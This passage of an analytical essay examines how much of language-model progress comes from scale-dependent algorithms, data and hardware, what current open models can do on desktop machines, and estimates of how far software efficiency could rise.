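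The finding that a few scale-dependent changes matter most is better supported than the total, because it held in all of the sensitivity tests. Henry Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), they reviewed published models and tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. From the literature, they estimate that the transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

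Later work suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated the role of scale. They treated the gain from a design called mixture of experts as a constant factor of two. Such a model contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with training compute.

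In his review, Ho accepts that scale dependence explains much of the measured progress, though he calls the extrapolation heroic. He also points out that scale dependence can't explain why models had improved a great deal in the previous year without much growth in training compute, since gains that depend on scale should have stalled.

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. If developers invented nothing new but trained ever larger transformers with mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that those models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs. They would stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Someone using an old baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress years after the last invention.

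### Training on a small machine

A training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would take an RTX 4090 at peak speed about two minutes, and the 1995 Pentium nearly a year and a half. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at this scale, about a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 32 times faster in ten years, so better chips may have mattered more than better algorithms for the smallest training runs.

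The graphics card would take a little over three hours to use a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought estimates that training at this budget became 155 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, and 21,400 times more efficient for developers who kept increasing their budgets. These estimates use an earlier version of the same paper, which gave higher totals. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

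It is therefore a mistake to project the eight-month halving time forward until training a powerful model fits on a desktop machine, because the efficiency gains may not carry over to smaller training runs. If the gains depend on scale, a developer who uses less computation also loses some of the efficiency needed to make the smaller run sufficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that their results were not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

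This counts against somebody soon training a human-level mind at home with present methods, but much less against running one at home that a large company has trained. It also describes only one family of designs, and a method that learned as the brain does might not depend on scale as the transformer does.

### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people have been adding together several different kinds of progress. Leaving aside the transformer and the correction of 2022, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of two or three for mixtures of experts, up to 1.5 for the parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another two for tricks they didn't cover.

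He puts methods that let models handle longer texts in a separate category, because he has no good way to measure their value. Another category is optimisation, which means making a program run well on particular chips. The gains can be large at first. One method, FlashAttention, made some training runs three times faster. But the gains are limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

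A commenter on an earlier version posted figures that support him on this. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Engineers worked hard throughout, but much of their effort went into keeping larger and larger clusters of chips from slowing down.

Byrnes thinks Amodei's guess of four times a year partly counts this work twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but problems connecting them cut the share of peak speed it achieves from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring the share back up to 60%. Counting this as a 1.5-fold gain in software, while also counting all the new chips as extra computation, would count the same improvement twice. At four times a year, seven years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, which Byrnes finds absurd. Amodei offered the figure only as the current rate and described earlier progress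 as slower, but Byrnes doubts that it was much slower. Byrnes also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone.

The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of the field's more than forty innovations. One of the others, a training method called Muon, might alone double training efficiency. Byrnes first estimated the gain beyond the transformer at three to five times, then raised it to ten in response to comments like this. His figure is an informed guess, but it is hard to reconcile with a gain of thousands of times unless improvements in data are included.

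He checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week, for about $43,000. By early 2026 Karpathy could match GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests by training nanochat for three hours on eight graphics cards, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, halving every nine months.

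| Source of the saving | Byrnes's rough share |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 times |
| Better training data | 8 times |
| Total | 600 times |

Only the total is a measurement. For the first row, Byrnes used Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, and he chose the figures in the other rows to show that his account could fit the total. If he is right, the learning algorithm improved by about 26% a year, far less than the overall fall in cost suggests.

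Since May 2024, entrants in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Fixing the model and the target removes many of the problems with statistical estimates. But the contest measures time, so it can't separate better algorithms from better use of the chips. In 2024, for example, one entrant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of the standard programming library.

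One commenter on Byrnes's essay analysed the contest's records and posted a summary by Google's Gemini. Each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by about 43% up to about the twelfth record, and by about 31% after that. This looks more like ideas gradually running out than like steady exponential progress. However, the contest uses one tiny model, so its records wouldn't reflect any invention that only works at a large scale.

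### Better data

The last row in Byrnes's table, which covers training data, may be the most important. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, while Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. A model trained on educational text will probably do better on tests of knowledge than one trained on pages that were popular on Reddit, even if both learn in exactly the same way.

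Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain, because most of it comes from data. Epoch AI's review describes his evidence that developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, often to improve particular abilities. Developers also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data written by people, had revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025.

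This spending shows that developers think data is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much computation the data saves. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. Several studies tried to exclude models trained on the output of other models and still found very fast progress, so he isn't sure the argument fits the numbers.

A comparison of three older families of models suggests how large the effect of training data could be. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the computation. A commenter took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of books to train on, while the other two had about a tenth of a terabyte. Neither explanation is proven, but it would be odd for algorithms alone to make an older model ten times more efficient than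 newer ones.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12 over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

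These results are close to Byrnes's guesses of 8 and 5, published seven months earlier. But the two gains partly overlap. Patel and Han report that using both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or a factor of about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44.

Their largest computing budget equals about 33 hours on an RTX 4090 at peak speed, so this is also the best available measurement of progress at the scale of a desktop machine. A fifteenfold gain in six years is useful, but far below the rates in the first table. Some of the gap comes from what they left out, such as newly written text, text generated by other models, and all training after the first stage.

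Better data may help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that developers must choose a small model's training text carefully because its capacity is so limited, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering text helped when computation was scarce, but that with enough computation it was best not to filter at all. If so, data is an exception to the rule that large developers gain most from better software. The exception is limited, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of web pages only so much.

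### From training compute to running compute

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, or roughly 6 × N × D operations for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, regardless of how much text it was trained on. A fall in training compute therefore reduces the compute needed to run a model only if it comes from using fewer parameters.

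Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that better software had mostly helped models learn from less text, and had done little to help smaller models match larger ones. They attributed 6.4% of the progress between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to better use of data, 0.8% to better use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and more text. This result would count against running a human-level mind on a desktop computer, but Ho later wrote that small changes to the method sometimes reversed it.

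The correction of 2022 had the opposite effect. By the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a model with about 3 billion parameters can match the loss of the badly balanced one with 50 billion. The smaller model takes 3.7 times less compute to train, which looks minor beside other gains in training efficiency. But it is also about sixteen times smaller, which would matter to someone with a single graphics card. It fits easily in 24 GB, while the larger model fits only if its numbers are stored at very low precision.

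Other improvements reduce the need for one resource but not another. DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts saves computation in both training and running, but all 671 billion of its parameters must be stored. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 28 RTX 4090s. Multi-query attention, a method from 2019, saves no training compute by Josephson's estimate, but it reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text. Models that reason at length before they answer gain about as much as they would from ten times more training compute, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, but they use much more computation per answer.

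Developers can also reduce the computation needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more text than the 2022 advice recommends. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model a third of the size can reach the same loss if it has 5.3 times as much text. Training it takes about 1.8 times as much computation, so it looks inefficient by the usual measure, but each token it produces takes a third as much. Patel and Han say that leading models now go up to a hundred times beyond the recommended balance of text to model size for this reason.

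The same formula limits how small the model can get. Even with unlimited text, the term A/N^α remains, so a model with too few parameters never reaches the target. For a well-balanced model, the limit is about a tenth of the original size. Shrinking it further requires better data or a better algorithm, which would change the formula's constants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and has roughly an eighth as many parameters, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

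## What models on a desktop machine can do now

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computer. When a desktop machine can't run such a model, the limit is usually memory rather than arithmetic speed. The parameters have to fit in memory, and the processor has to read them again for every token it produces.

### Fitting a model on one card

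Two formulas cover most cases:

memory needed in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB of memory, more than the RTX 4090's 24 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the model to 15 GB, which leaves 9 GB for the text it is working on. If the model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, the card has to read all 15 GB each time. Its bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second limits the model to 67 tokens, or about 50 English words, per second.

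At that speed the card does about 4 × 10¹² operations per second, a twentieth of its peak, so a dense language model on a home computer leaves nearly all of the card's arithmetic capacity unused. Byrnes's ceiling for the brain is 25 times the card's actual rate.

A mixture of experts makes better use of the bandwidth. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

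| Model, at 4 bits per parameter | Memory needed | Read for each token | Highest speed on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 67 tokens per second |
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion with 3 billion in use | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 667 tokens per second |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion with 40 billion in use | 500 GB | 20 GB | does not fit |

Other delays keep real speeds well below 667. The newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, also has room for more precision. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* calculates that the 35-billion-parameter model would take 26.3 GB at 6 bits.

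The trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 21 RTX 4090s. On a PC with one card, 95% of it would have to stay in slower storage. A fast solid-state disk delivers about 7 GB per second, so if the needed experts were spread evenly through the model, fetching them would take nearly three seconds per token.

An old games console makes a good test of the speed formula. Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* describes a program that runs Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on a PlayStation 4, which went on sale in 2013 with 8 GB of memory. Most of the model's parameters take 4 bits and some take 3, for a total of about 4.8 GB. The console's memory bandwidth is 176 GB per second, so the formula gives a maximum of about 36 tokens per second. The developer claims 31 to 39 but doesn't say how he measured it.

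The program can run slightly faster than the ceiling because it drafts up to two tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. Reading the parameters once can then produce up to three tokens. This partly answers Cannell's objection that a machine running a single mind can use each connection strength only once per fetch, but it works only when the drafts are right.

The console can hold a spoken conversation and reply in seven languages. Nobody in 2013 had software that could do this on any machine, so for conversation at least, the hardware existed years before the programs did. But a 1995 home computer with 32 MB of memory would need 150 times as much just to hold the model.

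### Larger models on a desk

Some desktop computers let the graphics processor use all of the main memory. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them in use at a time. According to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*, it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, each with 512 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would take up 816 GB, and generating each token would require reading 42 GB. If the two machines take turns, each handling half of the layers, they can generate at most about 29 tokens per second.

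This setup barely counts as a computer that one person can buy. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) prices an alternative setup of four 256 GB machines at about $38,000. One of these machines could hold a medium-sized model such as Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. It has 276 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time, and would take 138 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

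People have also run very large models on ordinary PCs by leaving most of the parameters on disk. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that one program slowly ran a 1.5-terabyte model on 25 GB of main memory. Another program, Strata, runs a more heavily compressed model faster. *えっ! メモリ64GBのPCで7630億パラメーターのDeepSeekを!?*, from the Japanese site ASCII.jp (2026), reports that Strata ran a DeepSeek model with 763 billion parameters at 4 to 6 tokens per second. The PC had 64 GB of main memory and a mid-range graphics card with 12 GB, which together could hold less than a third of the 257 GB download. The download averages 2 bits per parameter.

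Byrnes's case for a single card needs a similar method, because a mind with 100 GB of knowledge would have to keep most of it off the card. Strata shows that a program can work this way at about the speed of human speech. That speed is still slow for a model that reasons before it answers. An earlier version of the DeepSeek model averaged 45,000 tokens per task in one set of tests, which would take two and a half hours at five tokens per second.

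### Scores against data-centre models

The strongest models that fit on one graphics card have around 30 billion parameters. The table compares four of them with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in November 2025. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic fields. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must fix or extend real software, and in NL2Repo-Bench it must write a whole software project from a description.

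| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.7 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 57.1 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 15.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 43.2 |

All of these numbers come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, which has an interest in reporting high scores. The column for Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, is from Qwen's later announcement. Developers normally test models at full precision. At 16 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB, so it has to be compressed to fit on a desktop graphics card, which may lower its scores.

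Independent tests also put small models close to the leading models of the previous year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39. GLM-5.1, the best open-weights model that needs a server, scored 51, and the best proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 57.

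Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones, so scores from different editions can't be compared. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in the company's ranking of small open models, *Comparação de modelos pequenos de IA de pesos abertos (4B-40B)*. By late November its score was 20 in the company's *Qwen3.8 27B*, although the model hadn't changed. A buyer who compared the 52 with the 57 from April might have wrongly concluded that a home computer had almost caught up with the best data centres.

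### How far behind a home computer is

Epoch AI has measured how long it takes for a model that runs on one top gaming card to match the best model of any size. Its August 2025 figure was 6 to 12 months for an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

On LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a year after that version's release. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma, though OpenAI has never confirmed that number. On GPQA Diamond, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75.

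The lag has stayed in the same range since then. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting within eight months of GPT-5's release, and Qwen3.8 27B reached Opus 4.5's level on most of the tests above nine months after Opus 4.5's release.

Open models in general are closer to the frontier than those that can run on a home computer, because many of them are too big for one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. That figure is relevant to a company with its own servers, but it doesn't describe what a person can run on one graphics card.

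Both lags are probably longer than they look. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* tested for a similar effect in open models of all sizes, using 17 benchmarks. The models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If the lag for models on a gaming card also grew by four months, they would be 10 to 16 months behind.

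### How small models improved

Much of the improvement came from distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Once BERT had been trained, training DistilBERT took 3% as much computation.

Distillation can also teach a model to reason at length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B further on solutions written by its own R1, a model about twenty times larger. In Epoch AI's table, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 32B scores 47 on GPQA Diamond and the distilled version scores 62. The same month, a group led by researchers at Stanford reached 59.6 by training the same model on only a thousand worked solutions. A thousand examples can't teach much graduate-level science, so most of the knowledge was probably in the model already,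 and the training got it to use that knowledge better.

Small models are also trained for much longer than before. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is more than a thousand per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Quantisation makes a finished model smaller by storing its parameters at lower precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so programs store a separate scale for each small group of parameters, to stretch those values over the range the group needs. The scales also take up space, which is why the "3-bit" parameters on the PlayStation use about 3.5 bits each. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that quantisation can't go below one bit. Quantising a 4-bit model further can therefore shrink it by at most another factor of four.

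The other main improvement, reasoning before answering, takes more computation instead of less. Qwen3.8 27B has several settings for how much it reasons, and its score on the November index depends heavily on the setting. Multiplying Artificial Analysis's time per task by the model's output speed gives the number of tokens per task.

| Setting | Score | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
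| No separate reasoning | 10 | 45,000 | 13 |
| Low | 16 | 80,000 | 20 |
| Medium | 18 | 88,000 | 23 |
| Highest | 20 | 111,000 | 29 |

Using about two and a half times as many tokens doubles the score. Because of its limited memory bandwidth, an RTX 4090 would need at least 25 minutes to generate the longest answers.

More reasoning doesn't always help. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a laptop. Turning reasoning on raised the smallest model's score from five correct database queries out of eight to all eight. The largest model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning, but only five out of ten in 14 minutes with it. Both results come from one developer and at most ten tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that a small model can always make up for its size by working longer.

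### Two measures of the trend

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to put all of this into one number in *Densing Law of LLMs*, which they first posted in 2024. They trained a series of reference models of different sizes on a fixed amount of text and worked out how benchmark scores rise with size. For any other model, they could then calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores. The model's density is

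density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across dozens of open models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly elevenfold growth a year.

Density can rise even without better algorithms. The reference models are trained on a fixed amount of text, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it for longer. Training on material that resembles the benchmarks also raises density. The trend follows the densest model at each date, so it describes the best small models rather than typical ones.

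*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, combines data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI on what it cost to run models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because hardware got cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. The paper removes the effect of margins by looking only at open models, which any hosting company can offer, and then divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a factor of about 3 per year, which the paper attributes to more efficient algorithms.

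The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. A small model that writes ten times as much text as a large one to reach the same answer has a high density, but it doesn't use much less computation. On a desktop machine, density determines whether the model fits in memory, and the wait for an answer depends on the total computation it takes.

Byrnes accepts the factor of 3 and thinks distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their outputs improve too, and pass thresholds that used to require a bigger model. If he is right, the record doesn't show that developers could have made the small models without the large ones. It also gives no reason to expect small models to keep improving at this rate if the large ones stop improving.

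### What small size costs

The number of parameters in a model limits how much knowledge it can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024) by training models on invented biographies that contained a known number of bits of information. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times.

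In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can store by training them on strings of random digits, which have no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. As they added more strings, the amount stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Bits stored per parameter | Capacity of a 30-billion-parameter model |
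|---|---|
| 3.6 (random strings) | 13.5 GB |
| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 7.5 GB |
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 3.8 GB |

These limits are close to Byrnes's first estimate of 10 GB for a person's memory and far below his later limit of 100 GB. But a language model, unlike a person, uses much of its capacity to store facts about thousands of subjects that no single person would know.

Compression can reduce the capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the facts that a model filled to capacity could recall to about 0.7 bits per parameter. For 30 billion parameters, that is about 2.6 GB. The suppliers of the 2-bit DeepSeek model say it matched the original's average score on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Those tests depend mostly on reasoning and widely repeated knowledge, so the scores could easily stay the same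 even if the model had lost rarer facts.

Small models do clearly worse than large ones on tests of factual recall. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for declining to answer. Scores can range from −100 to 100. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close this gap by reasoning for longer.

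The next small Qwen model shows how far knowledge and skill can come apart. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6 27B beats the 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding benchmark, though it has only a fifteenth as many parameters. On SuperGPQA, which tests knowledge of a wide range of academic subjects, Qwen's own results put it 4 points behind. (The large model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so the small one actually does more arithmetic for each token it writes.)

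It is harder to judge how well these models handle long tasks. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46 on tests where a model works through a job with software tools. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' small model nearly equalled the company's larger model overall, though the larger one is more than three times its size. But according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, the small model fell behind on tool-using tasks and factual knowledge, while beating the larger one on several tests of reasoning and coding.

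The absolute scores are still low. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8 27B completes 20% of the jobs in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark on its first try, about twice its predecessor's rate. Long tasks also need memory for everything the model has read and done so far. The PlayStation has room for 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model was built to handle.

Tuning for benchmarks should help least on unfamiliar problems. The extra four months on private benchmarks suggest that open models lose some of their apparent ability when developers haven't seen the questions. Lasn wrote his own tests, and the Gemma models passed nearly all the routine ones, such as extracting data from sentences. The smallest model, the only one he tested on every task, got two or three of six search patterns right and at best nine of twelve arithmetic and logic questions.

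### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy thinks a model doesn't need to store most of these facts. In June 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for ability. It might not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and look up the date. In an interview that October he guessed that a very good core might eventually need only a billion parameters. At 4 bits each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte, which would fit easily on any current phone but not in the memory of a 1995 home computer.

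The coding results support him, since Qwen3.6 27B outperformed a much larger model that knew more. The experiment with a thousand worked solutions also supports him, because it improved the model's reasoning without adding much knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model is a more extreme case, although it only solves puzzles.

But a core that looks things up has to recognise when it doesn't know something. Karpathy said so in the interview, and current small models are bad at it. A model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would score 0, so Qwen3.5 27B's score of −42 means it gave many wrong answers when it could have declined. Better training might fix this without adding parameters, since declining to answer doesn't require encyclopedic knowledge.

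It is less clear how much knowledge a model can give up before its reasoning suffers. An engineer who has never heard of metal fatigue won't think to look it up when a bridge cracks. Much of what experts know is a sense of which approaches tend to work, which they couldn't simply look up in a reference book. Nobody has built a core that can match a large model across many fields by consulting a library, so Karpathy's proposal is still a guess about how far reasoning can be separated from knowledge.

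Strata suggests a compromise, which is to store a mixture-of-experts model on disk. The model's knowledge is in its parameters, so it doesn't have to detect a gap in its knowledge and search for the answer. The network selects which experts to use for each token. The model needs a few hundred gigabytes of disk space, which is cheap, but it takes a lot of time to run.

### The distance from human-level capability

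A good home computer can now run a model that writes working software, reads images, and answers graduate-level science questions better than most scientists do outside their own field. Such a model can match people on exams, but human-level capability involves more than passing exams.

Desktop models are well short of a capable person across intellectual work as a whole, though. They give false answers to factual questions far too often, and they fail most of the long professional jobs in the hardest tests. They also don't learn permanently from their work. A person improves over a month in a new job, but a downloaded model's parameters don't change as it works, so the only new information it can use is what still fits in its working text. Someone could train it further at home, but that is a separate, clumsy process that can damage the model's existing abilities.

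Desktop models are weak on facts because they are small. Their fixed parameters are not a result of size, since the models in data centres usually have them too. Some of the gap between a desktop model and a person would therefore remain even if the desktop had a thousand times more memory. Closing it will take a different method of learning, whatever hardware that method needs.

Data-centre models have improved while small models were catching up with last year's. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Matching that score will be a much better test of later 30-billion-parameter models than GPQA Diamond, where there is little room left for improvement.

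## How much better software could still become, and what would follow

Nobody has seen the best possible software for a mind, so we can't measure how far today's software falls short of it. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, have instead estimated the gap by comparing how AI systems and people learn.

### A ceiling measured in human lifetimes

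Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Forethought compares this with a projected 10²⁹ FLOP for training GPT-6. It made that projection eighteen months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, assuming that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the finished model then got as much out of each operation as a person does, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less computation.

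Software could also become more efficient than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. A brain could also learn from far more experience than fits into one life. Its algorithm is constrained by biology, and people can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech. Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden estimated that removing these handicaps would save a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. Combined with the earlier factor of 100,000, that makes 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 10¹².

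The size of these numbers is easier to judge as time on a single graphics card.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on an RTX 4090 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, as projected in 2025 | 10²⁹ | 38 million years |
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ | 380 years |
| GPT-6 with software 10⁹ times better | 10²⁰ | 14 days |
| The same, 10¹² times better | 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes |
| The same, 10¹⁵ times better | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 seconds |

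In the last row, a whole education takes as many operations as the brain performs in one second by Byrnes's upper estimate. That is very hard to believe, although nobody has proved it impossible. The rows are also based on the assumption that a gain works as well on a small machine as on a large one, which has not been true of many of the gains in language models so far.

Both parts of the estimate are weak. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only 20 times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. Most of the first factor of 100,000 therefore comes from assuming that a model needs 5,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4 to match a person. The second part is a collection of informed guesses. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the forum version of the longer paper, a co-author explained that the estimate came from interviewing various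 people about how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level, then having others review the results. The co-author agreed that a much wider range would be fair.

Technologies have improved by similar factors before. The cost of a transistor fell about 10⁸-fold between 1969 and 2005. But early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced for the same job, so they had more room to improve than software would have if it already learned about as well as a brain.

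The estimate is also for the compute needed to train a model, not to run one. It supports the view that software could still improve a lot, but it can't be used to determine whether a human-level mind could run on a 1995 computer.

### Could AI systems do the work themselves?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider how fast software might approach its ceiling once AI systems can do all the research that people at AI companies now do. They suppose the number of chips stays fixed. Better software would then let a company run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the same chips. Those researchers would improve the software again, and so on.

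But improvements also get harder over time, because researchers find the easy ones first. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, but progress slows down if efficiency less than doubles. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and that research effort has probably grown more slowly. They conclude that a runaway process is plausible, and that the first fully automated AI researchers might produce dramatically better systems within months.

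Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to faster AI progress. Experiments need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Each new generation of AI also takes months to train. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need, so both could speed up too.

A more serious problem is the source of the six-month figure, which is a compromise between an eight-month halving time for training compute and a roughly four-month one for the price of running models. The price fell partly because hardware got cheaper, and the training figure comes from years in which developers used more and more chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain depends on scale, much of it would stop when the number of chips stopped growing. Forethought has since accepted that scale dependence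 is weak evidence against projecting past progress forward. It adds that the finding could support an argument for or against a runaway process, depending on other assumptions.

### One new idea or thousands of small ones

People who expect large gains disagree about where those gains would come from. Some think researchers soon get close to the best that any given approach can do, so a large gain requires a new approach. Others think large gains build up slowly from many separate improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find.

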